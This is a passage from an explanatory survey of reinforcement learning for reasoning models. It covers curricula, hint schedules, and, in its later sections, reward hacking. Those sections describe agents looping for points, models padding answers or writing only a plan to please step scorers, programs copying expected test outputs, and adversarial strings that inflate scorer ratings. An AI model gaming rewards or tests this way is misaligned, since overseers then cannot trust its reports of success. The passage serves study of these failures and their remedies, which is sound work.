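The oldest design is a fixed order from easy to hard. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, trace it to a 2009 paper by Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston, who wanted to help models learn faster and generalise better. An engineer scores every problem for difficulty, for instance by the number of steps in its solution. The model then trains on each level of difficulty for a set number of updates. (Researchers have also built curricula of tasks that a model can cheat on, to study how cheating develops.)

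The variance argument supports this design only in part. If a model already solves the easiest problems 95% of the time, the variance of its results on them is 0.0475, and it would learn faster from problems of medium difficulty. A fixed timetable can also move on too early, when the model still solves no problems at the next level, or too late, when it already solves every problem at the current one.

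Filtering removes problems that the model always or never solves. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops every group in which all the attempts succeed or all fail, so each update uses only informative groups. The discarded attempts still take as much compute to generate as the others. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.5%, an engineer would have to sample about 2,500 groups to get 100 useful ones.

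*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a balanced filter that favours problems on which the current model has a middling success rate. Such filters can remove many problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the model found no correct answer to more than half of them in 32 attempts at each.

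A filter should also recheck rejected problems from time to time. Zhu and Han used an outcome reward to train a model on a set that included 147 problems it had failed 64 times each. The average pass@8 on these problems rose to about 24% within 400 steps, then levelled off.

An adaptive sampler goes further and changes how often each problem comes up. After every group of attempts, a program updates its estimate of the success rate and, in a simple version, makes the chance of drawing the problem proportional to $p(1-p)$. Here is an invented example with three problems:

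| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at first | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Share of practice | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Success rate later | 98% | 85% | 30% |
| Share of practice | 5% | 36% | 59% |

Practice moves from B to C as the model improves, without anyone setting a timetable. But the model doesn't practice problems with an estimated success rate of zero, so those estimates never change unless the engineer adds occasional retries.

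*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests prioritized level replay, a sampler that prefers problems with a large average absolute advantage. With a pass-or-fail reward and an accurate estimate of $p$, that average is $2p(1-p)$, so it ranks problems in the same order as the variance does. *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play method, applies the idea to creating tasks. It gives the highest difficulty reward to tasks with an average score of 0.5 and keeps only those with an average between 0.2 and 0.8.

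None of these designs directly changes a problem's success rate. Zhu and Han point out that choosing among problems doesn't help if every problem has a success rate of zero.

### A growing length limit

Engineers can also change the limit on response length during training. DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that trained a small reasoning model, started with a short limit and raised it in stages. This is a curriculum, but the problems don't get harder as the limit grows. For a given model, a longer limit lets more attempts finish, so success rates can only rise. Starting with a short limit reduces the computing time for early attempts.

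However, a short token limit can hide what a model can do. If every correct solution the model writes takes 10,000 tokens, its success rate is zero with a limit of 8,000. Qu and colleagues found that such problems often aren't a challenge in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. They therefore used a limit of 32,000 tokens to decide which problems counted as hard.

Compressing too far can teach a model to guess early, as happened when Fu and colleagues trained one with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. They expect each dataset to have its own best training length, and suggest that for mixed datasets, engineers could select problems to suit the limit.

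### Does the order matter?

To isolate the effect of ordering, an experiment must keep the problems and the amount of training the same. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using three kinds of artificial problem whose difficulty they could set exactly. Difficulty was the number of steps in a chain of arithmetic in the first, the number of quantities to combine in the second, and the number of people in the third, a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

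The team trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights on the lower levels and tested them on higher ones. They compared random order with several easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of three of the GRPO-trained models on the hardest arithmetic problems, which were all harder than any in training.

| Model | Problem | Before | Random order | Easy to hard |
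|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 or more steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 or more quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 or more steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 or more quantities | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11 or more steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 or more quantities | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training had a large effect that barely depended on the order of the examples. The other schedules gave similar results. Mordig and colleagues suggest that models may learn surface patterns instead of the underlying rules, in which case order should matter less.

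A simpler explanation is that these models didn't need easy problems to get started. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B already solved 39% of the longest step problems in its training set and 4% of the training problems with the most quantities. Even at 4%, about 28% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Random order also puts some easy problems into every part of training, so the model can build on them under either schedule. Amani and colleagues cite supporting theoretical work, in which a curriculum helps when easy examples are rare in the mixture, but training on the mixture may be more efficient when they are common.

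Ordering problems by difficulty can even do some harm. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports an experiment on logical reasoning with three blocks of problems. Going from easy to hard favoured the hard problems and the reverse order favoured the easy ones, but uniform mixing did better overall than either. This is probably because the model was best at what it had practised last. Replaying some problems from earlier blocks helped most clearly on the earlier or easier problems.

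Other experiments do find an effect. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares forward and reverse orders on mathematics for three base models, with the data and training budget fixed. It measures difficulty in five ways and concludes that order alone can substantially change the results. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports mixed results. Random order usually matched the curriculum's best score, but random order's scores varied more during training. The curriculum led 0.322 to 0.258 at one step and trailed 0.322 to 0.387 at another. The comparison used only one random order, so these gaps could be due to chance.

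Some apparent benefits of ordering come from leaving problems out. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effects of selection and order in pre-training. It took the data that a model had seen before its best checkpoint under a curriculum, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled selection did better than random sampling from all the data, and the ordered version did better still. But next-token training always has a target to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on problems where no attempt succeeds.

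The case for training on easy tasks is strongest when the model's success rate on the hard tasks starts at zero and the easy tasks teach a skill that the hard ones require. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles met both conditions only when the easier puzzles also involved colour patterns. Mordig and colleagues' problems required similar skills at each level of difficulty, but the model's success rate on most of them started above zero.

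### Moving the starting point backwards

Unlike ordering, hints raise the model's success rate on the problem itself. The simplest hint is the beginning of a correct solution, which the engineer shortens as the model improves.

Salimans and Chen used this method in 2018 to train a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single demonstration. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* describes an early trial of the method with a language model, Llama 2 7B, on the GSM8K word problems. Amani and colleagues call the gains from that trial negligible. The researchers who ran it suspected that the method would work better on a harder dataset with more steps per solution.

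Xi and colleagues developed a reverse curriculum for language models in 2024. In its basic form, the model starts near the end of each solution, and the starting point moves back towards the beginning in stages, for all problems at once. Performance could drop sharply when the stage changed, and the model could get worse at the earlier stages. Their method, R3, mixes all the stages throughout training. It cuts each solution at natural breaks such as new lines or, where there are none, into a fixed number of pieces. Each piece provides a separate starting point. R3 therefore has no real schedule, and it gives an easy problem the same hints as a hard one.

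### AdaBack, one problem at a time

Amani and colleagues' method, adaptive backtracking or AdaBack, sets the length of the hint separately for each problem. It keeps a range from $\rho_{\min}$ to $\rho_{\max}$, which at first runs from 0 to 1. On each visit, it draws a number $\rho_t$ at random from the range and reveals that share of the solution. The model writes several endings with an average reward of $r_t$, and the program compares this with a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.5:

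$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if } r_t<\tau: &\quad \rho_{\min}\leftarrow\rho_t\\
\text{if } r_t\ge\tau: &\quad \rho_{\max}\leftarrow\rho_t,\quad \rho_{\min}\leftarrow 0
\end{aligned}$$

After a poor result, the next hint will be at least as long. After a good one, it will be no longer than the last, and may disappear altogether. Suppose the model makes eight attempts on each visit to a problem:

| Visit | Range | Share revealed | Correct attempts | New range |
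|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100% | 60% | 2 | 60–100% |
| 2 | 60–100% | 80% | 6 | 0–80% |
| 3 | 0–80% | 30% | 0 | 30–80% |
| 4 | 30–80% | 50% | 5 | 0–50% |
| 5 | 0–50% | 10% | 1 | 10–50% |
| 6 | 10–50% | 20% | 4 | 0–20% |

The upper end of the range never rises, so a lucky result shortens the hints permanently. If the model's true success rate with some hint is 30%, it still gets at least four of eight attempts right about 19% of the time.

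Raising the lower end after a failure also reduces practice without hints. After the third visit, the model would see at least 30% of this solution until it next succeeded. Amani and colleagues found that too little practice without hints slowed learning, so they withhold the hint in 10% of cases, whatever the range.

The six visits in the table also require six passes through the dataset. In a large dataset, training visits most problems only a few times. A new problem's range then comes from running averages over all the other problems, so the method is less tailored to each problem than it sounds.

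Amani and colleagues first tested AdaBack on an artificial task with 16 steps. At each step, the model writes one bit freely, then a second bit that it must calculate from the first, an input bit and the previous result. Random guessing gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts. The team trained Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 examples, starting with supervised fine-tuning, which taught it the format but not the calculation. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward then stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct format. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations, while with R3 it reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000.

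On ordinary mathematics, the differences were much smaller. The table shows test accuracy for Llama 3 base models with 1 and 3 billion weights. DeepScaleR here refers to the project's dataset, which is the hardest of the three.

| Method | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 1B | MATH, 3B | DeepScaleR, 1B | DeepScaleR, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 7.9% | 63.7% | 6.4% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
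| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 36.7% | 72.7% | 7.4% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| R3 | 41.5% | 74.2% | 7.8% | 19.2% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| AdaBack | 39.2% | 73.3% | 9.1% | 19.1% | 9.0% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then AdaBack | 43.2% | 70.7% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 9.5% | 12.5% |

The models in the top row never saw a worked solution, so comparing them with the others isn't fair. AdaBack by itself scored 0.6 to 2.5 points higher than fine-tuning followed by an outcome reward. R3 did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K, where line breaks separate the steps neatly, but worse on DeepScaleR, where solutions vary more in length and layout.

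AdaBack made no difference for Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on MATH or for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Both models quickly solved nearly all their training problems without hints, so few problems remained where a hint could help.

### Does skill with a hint carry over?

The update skips the hint, so a model whose hints always contain the decisive idea can learn to finish a solution from that idea without learning to find it. In Zhu and Han's formal account, training with hints raises the average reward on prompts that contain part of a solution, but an update that does this can raise or lower the reward on prompts that don't, which is what a test measures.

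There is still reason to expect some transfer from practice with hints to attempts without them. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model can reliably reach the answer from certain intermediate points once it has learned how to continue from them. Suppose, for example, that without a hint the model reaches such a point in 2% of attempts and then finishes correctly 5% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, and 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If practice with hints raises the chance of finishing correctly from 5% to 60%, the model solves the problem without a hint in 1.2% of attempts, and 9.2% of groups contain a success. The model still has to reach the intermediate point by itself, but it earns a reward more often when it does.

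Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) uses one fixed hint per problem. Before training, the researchers give the model beginnings of several lengths from a reference solution, which may be human-written, and choose the shortest that leads to a success. If none does, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts for these problems contain the hint, with an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it. The other half contain only the problem.

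Since the hint never gets shorter, the model has to go straight from solving problems with the full hint to solving them with none. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models can do this because they check and revisit earlier steps. When the model goes back over the hint, it practises from points nearer the start of the problem, which it might also reach without help.

They tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the original instruction reused ideas from the hint when solving the problem without the hint, while the other model used a different approach. The result fits their explanation, although the new instruction may have changed more than the amount of backtracking. The result is also relevant to the comparison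 in which progressive point matching beat POPE, because Fu and colleagues describe POPE as using the instruction not to restate the hint.

### When easy problems get in the way

For their main experiment, Qu and colleagues chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They trained the model on these alone or with easier problems, and tested it without hints on the same hard problems and on the HMMT competition.

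| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt: no hints / POPE | Hard set, 16 attempts: no hints / POPE | HMMT 2025, one attempt: no hints / POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% / 15.5% | 32.9% / 42.5% | 31.0% / 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% / 14.3% | 23.8% / 38.9% | 37.2% / 38.1% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 14.0% | 25.1% / 36.4% | 37.0% / 40.5% |

Before training, the model solved 0.6% of the hard set with one attempt per problem and 7.4% with 16, so it could already solve some of them. A filter that keeps only problems the model fails 128 times in a row would still keep about half of the problems it solves 0.5% of the time.

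Training on only the hard problems, without hints, raised the success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%. Hints added only about two more points, although they added almost ten with 16 attempts. The gain without hints doesn't fit well with Qu and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning fails on hard problems. On a subset of the same problems, Fu and colleagues found that an outcome reward changed nothing. They trained with limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, while Qu and colleagues allowed 16,000, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

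On the hard set, adding about 1,000 easy problems lowered the success rate with one attempt (the first figure in each pair) from 13.6% to 2.2%. The model improved on problems of ordinary competition difficulty, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 49.6% to 61.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute the loss on hard problems to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of problems where it earns none.

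Some of the loss may have occurred simply because only about a fifth of the problems in the largest mixture were hard. POPE also gave the hard problems a larger share of the practice, because each appeared both with and without its hint. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of interference. The team trained the model on one hard problem together with either a closely related easy problem or an unrelated one. The two easy problems were about equally easy for the model at the start, and the hard problem had the same share of the training set in both runs. The model learned the hard problem more slowly alongside the unrelated one. As with the factory puzzles, what the model learns from the easy task matters as well as how easy the task is.

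### How much practice without hints?

Zhu and Han compared several hint schedules on the same problems. From a set of 2,000, they took the 147 that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times, and had a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write solutions in steps. They put some or all of the steps in the prompt as a hint, and Qwen3-1.7B then wrote a complete solution of its own. Within eight attempts, it solved 2.2% of the problems without a hint, 34% with a quarter of the steps, and 85% with all of them.

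They also proposed a schedule called Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), which removes the lower end of AdaBack's range so that a failure no longer rules out short hints. The program shows the model a random number of steps from 0 to the current maximum, $g$, with each number equally likely. When at least half of the attempts succeed with fewer than $g$ steps, that smaller number becomes the new maximum. The chance of practice without a hint is 1 in 11 when the maximum is ten steps and 1 in 4 when it is three. Once the maximum reaches zero, the hints stop permanently. By the end of training, about 60% of visits under MFC had no hint, compared with about 40% under AdaBack.

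The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, after 1,200 training steps.

| Method | Training problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 36.8% | 22.9% |
| Outcome reward, no hints | 2,000 mixed | 44.3% | 31.3% |
| R3-style mixture of five hint lengths | 128 hard | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| AdaBack | 128 hard | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| MFC | 128 hard | 47.3% | 34.0% |

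More practice without hints was associated with better results on both models. MFC beat AdaBack by only 1.5 and 1.2 points, but this is consistent with the 10% rule that Amani and colleagues had to add. MFC also widened the range of problems that the larger model could solve. Given 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, the model solved 57.8% before training, 60.0% after ordinary training on the 2,000 problems, and 70.0% after MFC. This is better evidence of new ability than Fu and colleagues' comparison, which stopped at eight attempts.

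Zhu and Han describe the result as a sixteenfold gain in data efficiency, meaning that training used fewer problems. Computing time was about the same for all the methods. The hints also brought in knowledge from a stronger model that was missing from the run on 2,000 problems. Imitation alone doesn't account for the gain, since fine-tuning the larger model on the same solutions raised its average only to 39.8%. Qu and colleagues' result with hard problems alone raises the question of how much of the improvement came from the choice of problems, but the comparison doesn't include a run on the 128 hard problems without hints.

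The method also requires a solution to each problem. Zhu and Han had to leave out 11 of the 147 problems because DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to solve them.

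## How do models exploit rewards for partial progress?

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting round the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. Instead of finishing the course, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

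DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate how shaping rewards that don't come from a potential can change the best policy, as happened with the circling bicycle. Strictly speaking, the targets were the agent's entire reward rather than an addition to it. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. In both cases, the fault is that the agent is rewarded for something that usually accompanies the goal but that it can also get without reaching the goal.

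Every reward for partial progress gives a language model one more thing to exploit, and the risk is greatest on hard problems. When every attempt in a group fails, only partial credit distinguishes them. If one attempt earned more partial credit by padding its answer, the update makes padding more likely, and the outcome reward does not counteract this.

Outcome rewards can have loopholes too. For the film quotation, Clay and colleagues rewarded any response that contained the line. A model could improve its chances of including it by rambling, so they added a length penalty.

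### Padding a solution with safe steps

A process reward model usually gives high scores to safe sentences, such as a restatement of the question or a plan. When the step scores are added up, each such sentence raises the reward.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) analyzed a real nine-step solution with a wrong answer. The first three steps were planning, and the other six were attempts to solve the problem. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step to the end. That sum was positive for the planning steps and negative for all six solving steps, including two that the scorer had rated well. An update on this solution therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Models the team trained this way learned to plan without solving anything.

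The team's remedy, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. Here is an invented example, with step scores between −1 and 1:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Minimum, plus 1 if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Solution with a mistake | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The same mistake, with five restatements added | the same, and five more of 0.9 | 5.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
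| A plan and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the sum, the padded wrong solution beats the correct one. Even with an extra point for its correct answer, the correct solution would score only 4.2 against 5.1. With the minimum, padding doesn't raise the score, but the plan with no solution scores highest, because a model that attempts less has fewer chances to make a mistake.

In training, PURE also has to divide the credit among the steps. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its credit, and the steps after it get zero. The team approximates this by reweighting each score $r_i$ and then adding up as usual:

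$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. With $T=0.1$, which the team used, the two bad steps in the mistaken solution get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The total is −0.57, close to the true minimum of −0.6.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a scorer trained on OpenAI's human step labels. With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. As in the example, also rewarding correct answers did not prevent the collapse, though the team could check answers for only a tenth of the problems. With the minimum rule and no answer checks, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with an outcome reward.

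At about step 270, however, the model trained on minimum scores alone began to give empty or irrelevant answers, such as a polite phrase. Its step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The team saw this in every run that used only step scores. They think it happens because the scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless sentence can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

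Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same failure with another scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The collapse probably came sooner than in the PURE experiments because a model that small can rarely solve AIME problems and so has little to gain by trying.

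The last column of the table suggests that checking some final answers helps with this second failure. When Cheng and colleagues combined minimum scores with answer checks on 800 of about 8,000 problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%, five points higher than with an outcome reward on every problem. However, 4.5 of those five points come from one benchmark of 40 questions. On two other base models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points. The benefit seems real, but smaller than five points.

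Even this combination can fail. In one run with doubled step rewards, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a repetition detector to give such solutions no reward hardly helped, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

Models can also exploit the way a solution is divided into steps. One version of PURE compared each step's score with the average step score of the other attempts, which put solutions with many steps at a disadvantage. The model then wrote its whole solution as one step. The models that Liu and colleagues trained instead split their reasoning into tiny steps, because their reward favoured that.

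### Fluent reasoning that is wrong

When Tiwari and colleagues repeated their experiment with a scorer called Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the model wrote elaborate solutions that didn't work, a failure that is harder to notice than an empty answer. The scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, and the researchers used its estimate after the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%.

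To find out what the scorer was rewarding, the researchers took the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's scored 0.641, and the rephrased versions scored 0.472. Wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The researchers attribute the rest to content, but much of that content must have been wrong, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

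They also altered existing solutions, or the questions that went with them, and measured the average change in score. These figures are for the versions of the two scorers with 7 billion weights:

| Change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

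Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The table supports this for Skywork, which barely reacted to false assumptions. The Qwen scorer usually reacted to them, but in training it failed on responses that contained no reasoning.

In a third test, the researchers used an optimisation algorithm to search for strings of 100 tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. On problems that the search hadn't used, the strings raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen scorer's fell. Each average covers only eight solutions. The Qwen scorer resisted this search best, but it also gave full marks to a single empty sentence, so passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a scorer will hold up in reinforcement learning.

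One possible remedy is to reward steps only when the final answer is right. Wrong solutions then earn nothing, whether elaborate or empty. However, a group in which every attempt fails again provides no signal. The rule can still help a model prefer sound solutions among those with correct answers, but it doesn't prevent padding. If the scores are summed, the correct solution in the earlier example would earn 7.7 with five restatements added and 3.2 without them.

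### Passing some of the tests

Programmers can test code by running it, so code that only looks right earns no reward. But a program can pass tests without doing the task, for example by always returning the most common answer or by containing the expected outputs for particular inputs.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed makes it easier for a model to learn to cheat by copying expected outputs into its program. Suppose there are ten tests and the model can see them. A program that contains all ten expected outputs would earn a full outcome reward, but the model may hardly ever write one. With partial credit, a program that contains one expected output earns 0.1, and one that contains two earns 0.2. As such programs become common, the group's average reward rises and only programs with more copied outputs get a positive advantage, so the model learns the full cheat by successive approximation.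 Hiding the tests prevents the copying, though a program can still earn substantial partial credit by returning a common answer.

Yang and colleagues describe another reward for code, based on how closely a program's structure matches that of a reference solution. A program with one wrong operator could match almost perfectly but never give the right result.

Partial credit can also keep a model stuck on an incomplete solution even when the model isn't cheating. This happened on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, where almost all the reward went to programs that didn't work.

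An engineer can cap the reward for a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues set the cap at 0.5 and the reward for a correct answer at 1, so no failure can score higher than a success. But a model that always fails and gets 0.5 still averages more reward than one that gets either 1 or 0 and succeeds less than half the time. Lowering the cap to 0.05 reduces that threshold to 5%.

Many versions of GRPO undo part of the likely benefit of a low cap because they divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, four earning the cap and four earning nothing. The advantages are then +1 and −1 whether the cap is 0.5 or 0.05. Until an attempt in the group succeeds, the algorithm reinforces a cheat that earns the cap just as strongly in either case. Liu and colleagues left out the division, for the separate reason that it could produce extreme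 values.

Engineers can also withdraw partial credit, as Sun and colleagues did after about 100 steps. A more gradual version would multiply the credit by the share of attempts that fail. If six of eight attempts succeed, a partial score of 0.8 shrinks to 0.2. This works as intended on problems that the model is learning to solve. But if the model has settled on copying outputs and all of its programs fail the hidden tests, the share of failures stays at 100% and copying still earns full partial credit. Ending partial credit at a fixed step removes this reward, but what the model can learn afterwards depends on how often it still writes a correct program.

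### How hard can one optimise a learned score?

The failures described so far were sudden and would have been obvious to anyone who read the outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a more gradual loss of quality, using reward models that score whole answers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard. They used it to choose between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

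That score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The results fit two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first is for choosing the best of $n$ answers by the small model's score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. The true score peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ reaches its highest true score, 1, at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 answers lowers the true score to 0.75, even though the small model scores the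 chosen answer higher.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak lay, although they tried only two sizes. By their formula, dividing the training into $k$ stages and training a new reward model for each adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final score. This assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test.

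Training without a reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on pairs of answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

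How far it is worth optimising should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain $\Delta$ for a simplified model of the problem:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so there is little point in letting $K$ grow much beyond the logarithm. If $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the logarithm only from 7.6 to 14.5, which raises the limit on the gain by 38%.

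Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold judge of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The team selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the scores. Their theory also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others, so it leaves out faults that many answers can share, such as padding.

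### The penalty for moving away

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against overoptimisation, and Clay and colleagues list preventing reward hacking among its purposes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold judge's score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty helps only when an engineer sets it to stop the model near the peak in true quality, and finding that peak requires some measure of true quality.

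The penalty is also weak against exploits that require little change from the starting model. Cheng and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and their runs with summed scores still collapsed at step 25. At that coefficient, raising a response's probability from one in a million to certainty lowers the reward by only 0.014. A plan with no solution starts out far more likely than that, so the penalty for it is even smaller.

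A larger penalty coefficient would discourage exploits more, but it would also discourage the behaviour that partial credit is meant to teach. Suppose the original model stops after a plan 1% of the time and solves the problem 0.01% of the time. Training it to always stop after a plan adds 4.6 units of divergence, while training it to always solve the problem adds 9.2. The penalty is twice as large for the solution as for the exploit because it depends only on how rare each response was in the original model.

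## What else does the model learn from the behaviour that is reinforced?

An update strengthens whatever produced the rewarded attempt, which may be broader than the behaviour the trainer intended. Suppose a prompt asks an arithmetic question with four possible answers and mentions that another person suggested D. The model chooses D, which is correct. It may have done the arithmetic or followed the suggestion. The reward is the same either way, so the update can strengthen a habit of following suggestions along with any skill at arithmetic. This can happen even though the reward has no loophole, since only correct answers are rewarded.

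Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bases its "behavioral selection model" on this idea. A pattern in a language model's processing becomes more common the more it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced. How likely the pattern was beforehand also matters.

### When following a hint pays

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measured the effect with prompts like this one in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion weights, on four-option arithmetic questions. The prompt told the model to answer with a single letter, so it had no room to write out its working. The reward depended only on whether the letter was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control had no hints.

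The researchers tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The hints had almost no effect on the models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or on those trained without hints.

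With four options, following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. Following a hint that is right half the time is better than guessing, and was probably easier for a model this small to learn than mental arithmetic. The model came to rely on that hint even though it was wrong in half of the training questions.

### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which the biologist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Here, the population consists of prompts paired with responses. A function $s$ scores each pair for the trait, for instance 1 if the response follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score over the responses that the model gives. For each response, $\omega$ is its probability after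 an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait level is then

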